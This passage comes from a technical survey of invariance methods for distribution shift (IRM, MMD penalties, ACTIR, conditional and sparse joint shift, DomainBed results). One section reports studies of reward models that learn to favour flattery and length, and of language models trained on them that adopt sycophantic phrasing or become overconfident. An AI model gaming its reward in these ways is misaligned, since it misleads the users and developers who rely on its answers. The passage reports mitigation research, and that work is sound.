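The best weights that satisfy this are 0.10 for the lesion and −0.17 for the camera. The penalty has made the camera more important than the lesion and given it the opposite sign from its association in the data. The regression must use the camera to cancel a real difference in how many patients are ill.

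If we match the means within each class instead, the camera's weight has to be zero, because its frequency differs between the clinics among both ill and healthy patients. The lesion's weight is then 0.60.

The same kind of cancellation helped in Chen and Bühlmann's second linear problem, described earlier. P(Y) stayed fixed there, so the irrelevant input cancelled only a nuisance shift.

### Why invariant risk minimization needs balanced classes

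Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training domain at the same time:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_d R_d(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_d(\,\cdot\circ\varphi) \text{ in every domain } d$$

Here R_d is the risk in domain d. Finding the best classifier in each domain at every training step would be slow, so the practical version adds a penalty on the gradient of each domain's risk with respect to w. The gradient is zero where w is optimal.

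The best classifier depends on P(Y|φ), so IRM in effect requires Y to be independent of the domain given φ, which is the confounded-descendant invariance. In the anticausal graph, this generally fails even for the ideal φ, because U changes the class proportions. For example, a patient with a lesion has a 65% chance of illness at clinic F and an 89% chance at clinic G, and IRM would penalize the use of the lesion as a feature because of this difference.

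Rebalancing removes the problem. Each ill patient at F gets a weight of 0.50/0.32 = 1.56 and each healthy one 0.50/0.68 = 0.74, with the two weights swapped at G. Both clinics then have balanced classes, and a lesion means an 80% chance of illness at either. Once the class proportions agree, a match in P(φ|Y) implies a match in P(Y|φ), so features that satisfy the anticausal invariance also satisfy IRM's. The converse doesn't hold in general. The resulting classifier is tuned to balanced classes, so a new clinic with other proportions would need the posterior correction described earlier.

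Coloured digits are the usual test for IRM. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) uses a version in which the label records whether a digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label 95% of the time in one training domain and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only shape would be right 75% of the time in every domain. In the test domain, ordinary training reached 28.2% accuracy and IRM reached 60.0%.

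The classes here are roughly balanced in every domain, which helps IRM. If 80% of the labels in the second training domain were positive, and the distribution of shapes within each class stayed the same, a shape that indicates the positive class would be correct 92% of the time in that domain and 75% of the time in the first. Because these rates differ, shape would no longer satisfy IRM's constraint.

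### When the nuisance is on record

Veitch and colleagues study a simpler case, in which the learner can observe the nuisance, or a proxy for it, in every training example, so one domain is enough. The marginal and conditional MMD penalties work as before, except that they compare the model's predictions for different values of Z instead of its features in different domains.

Under their theorem, the choice again depends on the causal graph. If Y causes X, an invariant predictor must be independent of Z given Y. If X causes Y and a common cause links Y with Z, it must be independent of Z overall. But selection can also link Y and Z. For example, a dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and perhaps only excellent horror films get that many. In that case, if the association is purely spurious and Y and Z have no common cause, the predictor must be independent of Z given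 Y, even though X causes Y.

Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z as just another name for the domain, and describe the similarity of the two sets of conditions as essentially a coincidence. If Z is a review's star rating and the domain is the website the review came from, we may want predictions that ignore the rating, but there is no reason to expect review quality to be the same on every website.

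They tested the theorem by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In a synthetic anticausal task, they added a meaningless suffix, correlated with the review's score, to common words such as "the", then switched the suffix in the test data. With the conditional penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and when predictions were stable, accuracy in the original domain fell sharply.

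In two more natural tasks, the nuisance was sentiment, and the test swapped positive and negative adjectives. Predicting whether a product was tagged as clothing is anticausal, because the product determines what people write. The marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swapped adjectives in this task, as we would expect from the camera example. Predicting helpfulness is causal, and the marginal penalty helped. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the graph also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed. Without any penalty, accuracy on the helpfulness task fell below chance once the association reversed strongly enough.

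None of this guarantees counterfactual invariance. Independence from Z is a property of whole distributions, while invariance concerns each individual input, so a model can satisfy independence without being invariant.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the analysis to several nuisances. They prove that no single independence condition is correct for every graph they consider, even with only one nuisance. In one experiment, a model had to classify toys in photographs, and the toy's category influenced the lighting. They tried four penalties on the relation between the model's output and the lighting.

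| Output made independent of lighting | Accuracy in the new domain |
| --- | --- |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and domain | 85.4% |

In the paper's graph, the stable features cause the label, so following the common rule would mean using the marginal penalty, which did worst. Conditioning on the class is right because the label also causes the lighting. Conditioning on the domain matters because the domains contained different toys, so the stable features also varied between domains.

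Methods that compared domains without using the lighting labels did much worse. Class-by-class MMD reached 65.8%, about the same as ordinary training (65.5%). The comparison somewhat favors the lighting penalties, which had information the other methods lacked. All the methods were also tuned on validation data that resembled the test domain, which a learner would not normally have.

### When nobody has recorded the nuisance

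Often nobody knows what the nuisance is. Jiang and Veitch address this for the anticausal graph, using several labelled domains in place of a record of Z. Their method, ACTIR, learns two sets of features: g(X), which should contain only stable information, and h(X), which should contain the rest. The prediction in domain d is

$$f_d(X)=g(X)+M_d\,h(X)$$

where the matrix M_d can differ between domains and g can't. They prove that if the two parts really separate stable from unstable information, g and h are independent given Y. Training enforces a weaker condition that is easier to compute, namely that g and h are uncorrelated once h has been centred within each class. For a new domain with no labels, the model uses g alone.

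On the coloured digits, ACTIR reached 70.3% accuracy, about 10 points above IRM and close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. With ten labelled examples from the test domain, it learned how colour relates to the label there, and its accuracy rose to 85.3%, while IRM stayed at 60.2%. Jiang and Veitch chose the training settings on a validation domain where colour agreed with the label only 20% of the time, so they tuned the method on data with a reversed correlation.

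Independence of g and h is necessary for the right split but doesn't guarantee it, so the method can settle on a wrong one. It also needs training domains that vary enough. When trained on photographs, art and cartoons and tested on sketches, ACTIR did 3 points worse than ordinary training. Jiang and Veitch suspect that training domains with colour gave it too little evidence about images without colour.

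### How far the model applies

Wang and Veitch acknowledge that it is unknown how often real domain shifts fit their model. The graphs leave out some plausible arrows. In the anticausal case, for instance, U must not affect the stable features except through the label. A clinic whose patients have a more advanced form of the disease would violate this assumption.

In the harder case, the hidden cause U directly influences both the label and the input's causal features. Reddy and colleagues think this case is the normal one. All three invariances can then fail together, since only the distribution given U stays fixed. In their example regression, Y rises with X inside every domain but falls with X when the domains are pooled. Ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as the mean, recovered the right sign because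 they carried information about U.

As evidence that this is common, Reddy and colleagues estimate the shifts in eight real tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and hospital readmission, and find all four kinds in each. A hidden common cause would produce this pattern, but so could several unrelated changes. The estimated sizes are also doubtful, because the change in P(Y|X) is around 2 for seven of the datasets, and the measure they use, mutual information, can't exceed 1 bit when the label is binary.

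### The same choice in reward models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem. They often train a reward model on pairs of responses labeled with the one people preferred, then use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the reward model may learn to give such responses higher scores even when they are no better.

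Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They group responses by the nuisance, such as length, and add the MMD between every pair of groups to the training loss. Their causal graph leads only to the unconditional penalty, which requires the model's features to be independent of the nuisance. For practical reasons, they also test a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

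In the flattery experiment, each prompt contained a question and the user's own hesitant answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of the pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 responses per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. (The user's answer was always correct, so this measures a habit of speech more than a willingness to endorse mistakes.)

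The theory can explain that result, although Wang and colleagues' own graph doesn't. They placed the phrase according to which response was preferred, so here the label caused the nuisance feature. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% were preferred, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward model that judged every response correctly would therefore score the two groups differently. It would incur the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one, because the phrase is unrelated to content among preferred responses and among rejected ones.

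Other nuisances gave mixed results. In three review datasets, Wang and colleagues arranged the training data so that a concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, was correlated with positive sentiment. The table shows their results, averaged over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the size of the concept's effect on predicted sentiment, so lower is better.

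| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | Accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always had the lowest bias, but on IMDB it was barely better than guessing whether a review was positive or negative, and a model that ignores the text is also unbiased. On a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the unconditional penalty had the best average score, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for ordinary training. In a separate experiment on long responses, both penalties improved on a simple length penalty. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between the two versions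 to future work. I suspect the graph differs from one nuisance to the next, but they didn't test that.

Both versions require someone to name the nuisance in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the features into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part. They train an adversary to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and use gradient reversal to train the features so that it fails. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery, but it isn't obvious why the method should have this effect. If length predicts preferences in the training data, this training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Nothing in the objective distinguishes length from quality, whereas Jiang and Veitch had several domains to tell the two apart.

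Removing one nuisance can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its responses got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the length penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that you can't tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a bias has disappeared or been replaced by another, because the trained model produces different responses from those in the set. They recommend measuring several biases at once on the trained model's own output. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared.

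## What can be done when P(Y|X) itself moves?

The same test result can go with different odds of illness at two hospitals for three reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

P(Y|X) may move because class proportions differ, as they do between clinics A and B, where a patient with the symptom has an 80% chance of being ill at A and a 31% chance at B. Reweighting the classes corrects for the difference if P(X|Y) has stayed the same.

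The link between a nuisance feature and the label may also change. If use of the new camera is correlated with eye disease in one region but not in another, the fix is to remove the camera's traces from the features and predict from the lesion.

The process that produces the label may also change. Suppose a hospital used to label readings above 140 as high blood pressure and now labels readings above 130 that way. The reading is still the right feature, so dropping it would only lose information. Class weights don't help either, because they multiply the old probabilities, and the old probability of a positive label at 135 was zero.

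Sometimes P(Y|X) moves only because the inputs omit a cause of Y. Suppose that at every clinic, 10% of 70-year-old non-smokers and 40% of 70-year-old smokers are ill. The overall risk for 70-year-olds is then 16% at a clinic where 20% of them smoke and 28% at one where 60% do. P(Y|X) differs between these clinics if X is age alone, but not if X also includes smoking. Recording who smokes would fix this, but alignment can't, because it only removes information from the inputs it has.

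### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Suppose a model reads a customer's review and predicts whether the customer ticked box 1 or box 2. On the source website, box 1 means "satisfied". Two target websites, K and R, receive identical sets of reviews, but box 1 means "satisfied" on K and "dissatisfied" on R.

Whatever φ is, its distribution is the same on both target websites. The alignment penalty is therefore the same, and so are the training objective and the classifier that comes out of it. But every label on R is the reverse of the label on K, so for any classifier h,

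$$\varepsilon_K(h)+\varepsilon_R(h)=1$$

In the earlier example with two intervals, a good φ existed, but the training objective didn't favor it over the others. Here no φ is good on both websites, because the right answer depends on a fact that the reviews don't contain.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes the same point about monitoring. Even if the inputs look exactly as before, the labels could be anything, so the natural estimate that accuracy hasn't changed can be arbitrarily wrong.

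One way around this argument is to include inputs that the label causes. The argument requires P(X) to be identical in the two targets, and such inputs make that much less likely. An illness alters a blood test, for example, but ticking a box doesn't alter a review that the customer has already written. Most of the methods below depend on such effects, and on some assumption about which of them stay the same.

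### Why conditional shift needs restrictions

Even when the features are effects of the label, unlabelled target data can't determine P(Y|X) if P(X|Y) can change freely. Suppose half the patients at a target clinic are ill, as at clinic A, and 26% have the symptom. Even if we know the share of ill patients, the symptom rates among the ill and the healthy only have to add up to 0.52. If the rates are 0.42 among the ill and 0.10 among the healthy, a patient with the symptom is ill with probability 0.81. If the rates are reversed, that probability is 0.19. More unlabelled patients would give a more precise estimate of the 26% but wouldn't show which pair of rates is right.

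Zhang and colleagues call conditional shift ill-posed in general for this reason. An earlier paper by Zhang and other coauthors, *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), restricts how P(X|Y) may change. Within each class y, the target's inputs are a shifted and rescaled version of the source's:

$$X_{\text{target}} = w(y)\,X_{\text{source}} + b(y), \qquad w(y)>0$$

With several inputs, each input has its own shift and scale, so the distribution within a class can move and stretch but can't change shape.

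For example, suppose a blood marker follows a bell curve among healthy people, while among the ill it starts abruptly at some level and then falls off exponentially. In the unlabelled target data, the density jumps by 0.15 at a marker value of 5, and far to the right it falls by a factor of e every 2 units, so the ill patients' curve starts at 5 and has a scale of 2. The height of an exponential curve at its start is the share of ill patients divided by the scale, so the share is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. Subtracting this curve leaves the healthy patients' bell curve. This recovers both class distributions and the class proportions without any labels. A learner can then transform the source examples to match these distributions, reweight them to match the proportions, and train on them with their original labels.

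The restriction only works if the classes have different shapes. Suppose both curves are bells, centred on 0 for the healthy and 4 for the ill, and the target has two equally large bells centred on 1 and 5. Each class may have moved up by 1, or the ill may have moved down to 1 and the healthy up to 5. Both are shifts within each class. If we knew instead that 30% of patients were ill in both domains, the bells would differ in size and we could match each one to its class. Without that knowledge, preferring the smaller movement is a further assumption, which Gong and colleagues build in by penalising large corrections.

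*Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* replaces the shift and scale with a neural network that maps source features onto target features by optimal transport, which moves them as little as possible in total. The network can represent much more complicated changes, but favoring small movements would again lead to the smaller change here, whether or not it was correct.

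Several source domains can supply evidence about which changes are plausible. Zhang and colleagues draw a graph of the dependences among the inputs and the label, and give every part of the distribution that varies between domains its own hidden parameter. Together these parameters are θ. They learn from the sources how θ varies, infer its likely values in the target from the unlabelled inputs, and average the predictions over them:

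$$P(y\,|\,x,\text{target inputs})=\int P(y\,|\,x,\theta)\,P(\theta\,|\,\text{target inputs})\,d\theta$$

If class averages moved by about 1 between sources, an explanation in which they moved by 3 and 5 gets little weight. The prediction depends only on the parameters for the label and its direct effects in the graph.

If none of the inputs is an effect of the label, the target inputs carry no information about how the label's process has changed. In the same formula, the label's probabilities sum to 1 for every value of its own parameter, so that parameter has no influence on P(X). In this case, the method relies on what happened in the sources.

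### Estimating the new posterior from an effect of the label

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, let the label's own process change arbitrarily and require some of its effects to stay the same. They split the posterior into two parts:

$$P_d(Y=y\,|\,X_S=x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_d(x)\big)$$

Here X_S is a chosen subset of the inputs. The function ρ_y is the same in every domain d, so a learner can estimate it from labelled sources. The function ψ_d may change between domains but doesn't involve the label, so the learner can estimate it from target inputs alone. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation.

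With two classes, let class 1 be the ill and class 2 the healthy, let X_S be age, and let illness raise a blood marker. Among 70-year-olds, the marker averages 3 in the ill and 1 in the healthy, at every clinic. A new variant of the disease has changed the risk at each age in some unknown way, and the new clinic has no labels yet. But its 70-year-olds have an average marker of 2.5. That average is a mixture of the two class averages, so if p is the share of 70-year-olds who are ill,

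$$2.5 = 3p + 1\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.75$$

In general, let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the marker's averages in the two classes and m_d(x) its overall average in domain d, all at age x. Then

$$P_d(Y=1\,|\,x)=\frac{m_d(x)-g_2(x)}{g_1(x)-g_2(x)}$$

The class averages belong to the fixed part, and m_d varies. The same equation gave clinic B's share of ill patients from its symptom frequency, but here it applies at each age separately. This treats the change as a label shift whose size can vary with x.

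Their sufficient conditions for any number of classes L are as follows.

- The label must have L − 1 direct effects among the inputs whose mechanisms and noise are the same in every domain.
- X_S must contain all the other direct causes of those effects. It may contain further inputs, but nothing that the label causes, directly or indirectly.
- The matrix of class averages, with one row per effect and a last row of ones, must be invertible at every x. With two classes, this means that g₁(x) and g₂(x) must differ.

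Each effect supplies one equation, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 supplies the last. L − 1 effects are needed because the method uses only their averages. The first condition fixes the effect's whole distribution given its causes, so the average of its square could supply another equation. When there are too few effects, Goddard and Xiang instead assume that the target posterior has a multinomial logistic form and fit its coefficients to the equations they have.

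Hidden causes of the label do no harm as long as they don't also influence the chosen effects. This is an advantage over methods that need P(Y|X) to be stable, since a hidden cause can easily make it unstable.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors if the class averages are close. An error of 0.1 in the marker's average changes p by 0.05 in the example, but would change it by 0.5 if the class averages were 3 and 2.8. The method also assumes that the effect is the same in the target. If the new clinic's laboratory reads 0.5 too high, a measured average of 2.5 means a true average of 2.0, and the true share is 0.50. Such an error could be detected from the unlabelled data only if the measured average fell outside the range from 1 to 3, which would make p negative or greater than 1.

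The classifier also predicts "ill" for every 70-year-old, regardless of the patient's own marker, because it uses the marker only to estimate the overall risk at that age. Suppose the marker is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class. By Bayes' rule, a 70-year-old with a marker of 3 is ill with probability 0.96, but one with a marker of 1 is ill with probability only 0.29.

### Choosing the effects, and the results

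Usually nobody knows which inputs are unchanged effects of the label. Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries every pair of a set of effects and a set X_S. It estimates the class averages from the pooled sources and the overall averages from the target, and keeps the pair with the lowest score:

$$\text{estimated target error}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs of sources}}\;\sum_{\text{effects}}\big|\text{difference in average residual}\big|$$

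A residual is the gap between an effect's actual value and the average expected for its class and x. If an effect's mechanism differs between sources, its residuals tend to differ too. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for larger problems Goddard and Xiang suggest a random or greedy search.

With no target labels, the first term is 1 minus the average probability that the classifier assigns to its own predictions, so it rewards confidence. As written, the formula doesn't keep these probabilities below 1. A pair whose averages have shifted badly in the target could therefore score better than a correct one, and the penalty compares only the sources. Their theoretical bound on the target error includes a term for how much the matrix of class averages differs between a source and the target, a difference that a learner can't measure.

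In the simulations, the label had one to five causes. The causes' averages were between 1 and 2 in the sources and between −2 and −1 in the target. The coefficients linking the causes to the label were between 1 and 2 in the sources and between −4 and 0 in the target, while the coefficients for the label's effects stayed the same. With two classes and one effect, Goddard and Xiang's method was right about 95% of the time, whether it estimated the averages with linear models or neural networks. An ordinary neural network was right about 45% of the time.

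They also tried two methods that look for stable predictors across the sources. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole of P(Y|X_S) to be stable, while stabilized regression requires only its average to be. Stabilized regression reached about 50% and seldom found any acceptable set of inputs, as we would expect when the process generating the label has changed. With up to six classes, the new method still did best, although its accuracy dropped when only one effect was available.

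These data satisfy the method's assumptions by construction. The source and target inputs barely overlap, so the class averages have to extrapolate, which is easy here because the true relationship is linear.

The physical test used a light tunnel, a tabletop device that sends light from a coloured LED through two polarizers to three sensors. The task was to predict which of three brightness levels the green light had. The brightness came from a different range (low, medium or high) in each of three domains, and each domain in turn was the target. The neural-network version of the method was the most accurate in all three cases, across 1,000 random subsamples each. The ordinary neural network and logistic regression reached at most about 50% accuracy when the target was the low or high range and 25% when it was the medium range.

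The experimenters set the green light's brightness themselves, so the change was mainly in the label distribution. A label-shift correction would have been a natural comparison, but none of the baselines used the target's unlabelled inputs. The results are therefore good evidence for adapting to the target, but weaker evidence for this particular method.

### The same idea for numerical labels

The method extends earlier work by Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, on linear models where Y is a number. One of their examples is

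$$Y=aX_1+X_2+N_Y,\qquad X_3=Y+X_1+N_3$$

where X₁, X₂ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, and a can take any value in a new domain. The best prediction from all three inputs is

$$E[Y|X]=\tfrac12(a-1)X_1+\tfrac12X_2+\tfrac12X_3$$

It depends on a, which we can't estimate by regressing Y on the inputs when Y is missing. But we can regress X₃ on X₁ and X₂. That gives E[X₃|X₁,X₂] = (1 + a)X₁ + X₂, and substituting it removes a:

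$$E[Y|X]=\tfrac12\,E[X_3|X_1,X_2]-X_1+\tfrac12X_3$$

The coefficients ½, −1 and ½ are now the same in every domain. Du and Xiang call such a relation the invariant matching property. Suppose a is 1 in the source and 3 in the target. The source predictor gives X₁ a weight of zero and has a risk of 1.5 in the target. The target regression of X₃ has a slope of 4 on X₁, so a must be 3. The corrected predictor has a risk of 0.5, the lowest possible.

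Aligning features would work against this, since the altered relation between X₃ and X₁ is the only evidence of the new value of a.

For a numerical Y in a linear model, Du and Xiang show that Y must have at least one effect, and one can be enough. If the variance of N_Y also changes, the relation above fails because X₃ then needs a different weight. A simpler relation still holds, E[Y|X₁,X₂] = E[X₃|X₁,X₂] − X₁. It predicts Y from its causes alone, as Goddard and Xiang's classifier can, and its risk is 1.0 instead of 0.5 when the variance of N_Y is 1.

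### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou reach a similar condition without a causal graph. They split the inputs into a small set X_I that may shift and the rest, X_R, and assume that

$$P_S(X_R\,|\,X_I,Y)=P_T(X_R\,|\,X_I,Y)$$

Under sparse joint shift, the joint distribution of the label and a small subset of the inputs, X_I, can change in any way. This reduces to label shift when X_I is empty, and includes covariate shifts that involve only a few inputs.

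Their motivating case is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before. Suppose 20% of customers used to leave in both North and South. Of those who leave, 60% have recently called customer support, compared with 10% of those who stay. The calling rate is now 30% in North and 15% in South. Setting 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) equal to each state's calling rate gives leaving rates of 40% and 10%. If the states are equally large, a single label-shift correction would estimate 25% for both. The probability that a customer who has called will leave used to be 0.60 in both states, and is now 0.80 in North and 0.40 in South.

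The shifting inputs correspond to X_S in Goddard and Xiang's method, and the stable inputs correspond to the effects. Sparse joint shift is a stronger assumption because it requires the whole distribution of the stable inputs to stay fixed, not just their averages.

Chen and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to specify which inputs shifted. It searches for weights w(x,y) that depend on the label and at most m inputs and make the reweighted source match the target's P(X). They prove that the true joint distribution is the only match if, for every candidate set of shifted inputs, the inputs outside both that set and the true set still distinguish the classes well enough, meaning that their distributions given each class are linearly independent. The shift must be sparse because once m reaches half the number of inputs, a wrong set and the true one can together cover all the inputs,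 leaving no stable input to identify the true joint distribution.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that this uniqueness should usually hold, but shows that it can fail under factorizable joint shift, which combines a label shift with a covariate shift. Several sets of class proportions may then fit the unlabelled data.

Chen and colleagues use the weights to estimate how accurate an existing model will be on new data, and on datasets with natural shifts they cut the error of that estimate by up to 66%. The weights also determine the target's posterior, which is proportional to w(x,y)P_S(y|x), and *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) derives a correction formula for it. Goddard and Xiang could therefore have included the method in their comparison, but they left it out because it doesn't estimate the posterior itself.

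### Aligning the predictions instead of the features

In domain generalization there are no target inputs to learn from, and some methods try to align posteriors across the sources. Invariant risk minimization is one. Another comes from Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, who argue that matching P(φ) or P(φ|Y) is stricter than necessary. If three domains' features lie in different places but on the correct side of one threshold, a single classifier works for all of them. They therefore require only that the most probable label be the same in every domain:

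$$\arg\max_y P(y\,|\,\varphi,\text{domain})=\arg\max_y P(y\,|\,\varphi)$$

They call features with this property hypothesis-invariant. The true posteriors are hard to estimate, so training uses the network's predicted probabilities instead. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for each pair of examples with the same label.

That penalty pushes all examples of a class towards the same output, which is a strong form of conditional alignment applied to the outputs instead of the features. This differs from the stated goal. A network with one final classifier gives the same prediction for the same φ in every domain, so comparing its predictions can't test whether the true posteriors agree.

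Wang and colleagues say that the approach can handle changes in class proportions, which is true if the features determine the label almost perfectly. The symptom at clinics A and B does not determine the label that well, and the most probable label for a patient with the symptom changes from "ill" to "healthy". The approach also assumes that a φ with the required property exists and that the property holds in the target as well as in the sources. A new labelling process in the target breaks the second assumption, and data from the sources cannot reveal this.

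The method averaged 96.0% accuracy on digits rotated by six different angles, with each angle in turn as the target, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training and 94.3% for DANN. On VLCS it reached 73.1%, against 71.2% for ordinary training and 69.6% for the adversarial method for conditional alignment. These gains are small, and accuracy on three of the four VLCS targets varied by 1.6 to 1.8 points between runs. In one setting with small training batches, the penalty raised accuracy on the digits from 58.7% to 86.8%, but ordinary training was far below its usual level. None of these experiments changed how the labels arose.

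### When only target labels will do

If the process that produces the labels has changed, and the inputs show no effect of the change that we can trust, someone has to label target examples. The number needed depends on how different the possible targets are. Suppose the target is either website K, where the old classifier agrees with 90% of the labels, or website R, where it agrees with 10%. Checking whether the classifier agrees with most of three labelled reviews identifies the website correctly 97% of the time. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the same accuracy would take about 360 labels. The number of labels needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference we need to detect.

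*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a lower bound of this form for prediction sets. A prediction set lists the plausible labels for an input and should contain the true label with a chosen frequency in each class. The proof uses two targets with the same P(X). Methods that set one threshold per class need on the order of 1/ε² labelled target examples, even if they know the source distribution exactly and have unlimited unlabelled target inputs. When there are many classes, the number of labelled examples must also grow with the logarithm of the class count.

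The source data can still reduce the work if the change has a simple form. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, assume that the log odds change by a weighted sum of a few known functions of x:

$$\text{logit}\,P_T(Y=1|x)=\text{logit}\,P_S(Y=1|x)+\beta\cdot T(x)$$

They first estimate the source posterior, then find β by logistic regression on the target labels. Label shift is the special case in which T(x) is constant. From clinic A to clinic B the constant is −2.2, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.31. (The formula for this constant in the paper has the opposite sign.)

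With n target labels and d adjustable weights, the excess error is at most on the order of

$$\Big(r+\sqrt{d/n}\Big)^{1+\alpha}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here r is the error in the source posterior, and α is larger when fewer inputs lie near the decision boundary. Maity and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate, again apart from the logarithm. So a model with ten adjustable weights needs ten times as many target labels as a model with one, however complicated the source posterior is. But the source must cover the target's inputs, and a β fitted to the wrong functions T(x) won't approach the true posterior. They used the method to adapt a model of ten-year mortality from UK Biobank participants of European ancestry to those of Asian ancestry, and its predictions were more accurate than the baselines'.

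How much a source label is worth can also vary. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) studies posteriors that differ between domains but cross 50% at the same inputs, so the best decisions are the same. In that setting, n source labels are worth about

$$n^{(2\beta+k)/(2\gamma\beta+k)}$$

target labels, up to a constant. Here β measures how smooth the posterior is (it is unrelated to the weights above), k is the number of inputs, and γ is larger if the source is less informative near the boundary. With β = 1 and two inputs, 10,000 source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels if γ = 1, and about 460 if γ = 2. The assumption of a common boundary rules out cases like websites K and R, where the source's decisions are wrong and not just imprecise.

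Target labels can also help choose between methods when nobody knows what has changed. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) proposes fine-tuning several models that earlier methods have adapted. Its lower bounds cover linear models in which the weights from the label to its effects change, the case where Goddard and Xiang's method fails.

In practice a few dozen labels can make a visible difference. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, trained models on census-type data from one US state and tested them on another, for 7,650 pairs of states and tasks. They turned each person's record into a sentence, used a language model to convert it into features, and trained a small network on those. Fine-tuning that network on 32 labelled people from the target state improved performance on the public health insurance task by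 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 settings with the worst shifts. (The version without fine-tuning also used 32 target labels, to choose its settings.)

Zeng and colleagues attribute many of these shifts to missing variables, like smoking in the earlier example, so they also added a Wikipedia description of each state's economy to the inputs. Combined with fine-tuning, this raised the score on the insurance task by another 1.4 points on average and 1.7 points in the worst settings.

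## What do benchmarks and real datasets show?

Most of the experiments so far come from papers that introduced a method, each with its own datasets, networks and tuning. A fair comparison of matching P(X), matching P(X|Y) and ordinary training has to hold these constant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this in 2020 with DomainBed, a test bed for domain generalization, and found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point of average accuracy.

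### DANN, C-DANN and ordinary training under one protocol

DomainBed trains on all but one domain of a dataset and tests on the one left out, taking each domain in turn. It tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, for every method. For the main comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz kept the combination with the best accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. They ran the whole study three times, including the search for settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

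The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains in percent, with standard errors. DANN matches P(X) and C-DANN matches P(X|Y).

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DANN | C-DANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 51.9 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 1.1 | 82.8 ± 1.5 |
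| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 65.6 ± 0.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 48.4 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 38.4 ± 0.0 | 38.9 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |

C-DANN beats DANN by half a point on DomainNet, the only dataset where the difference between them is clearly larger than the noise. Both score more than 2 points below ordinary training there, which is far beyond the noise. On Office-Home, both score about 2 points below ordinary training, and on VLCS, DANN scores 1.3 points above it. These differences are borderline because three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

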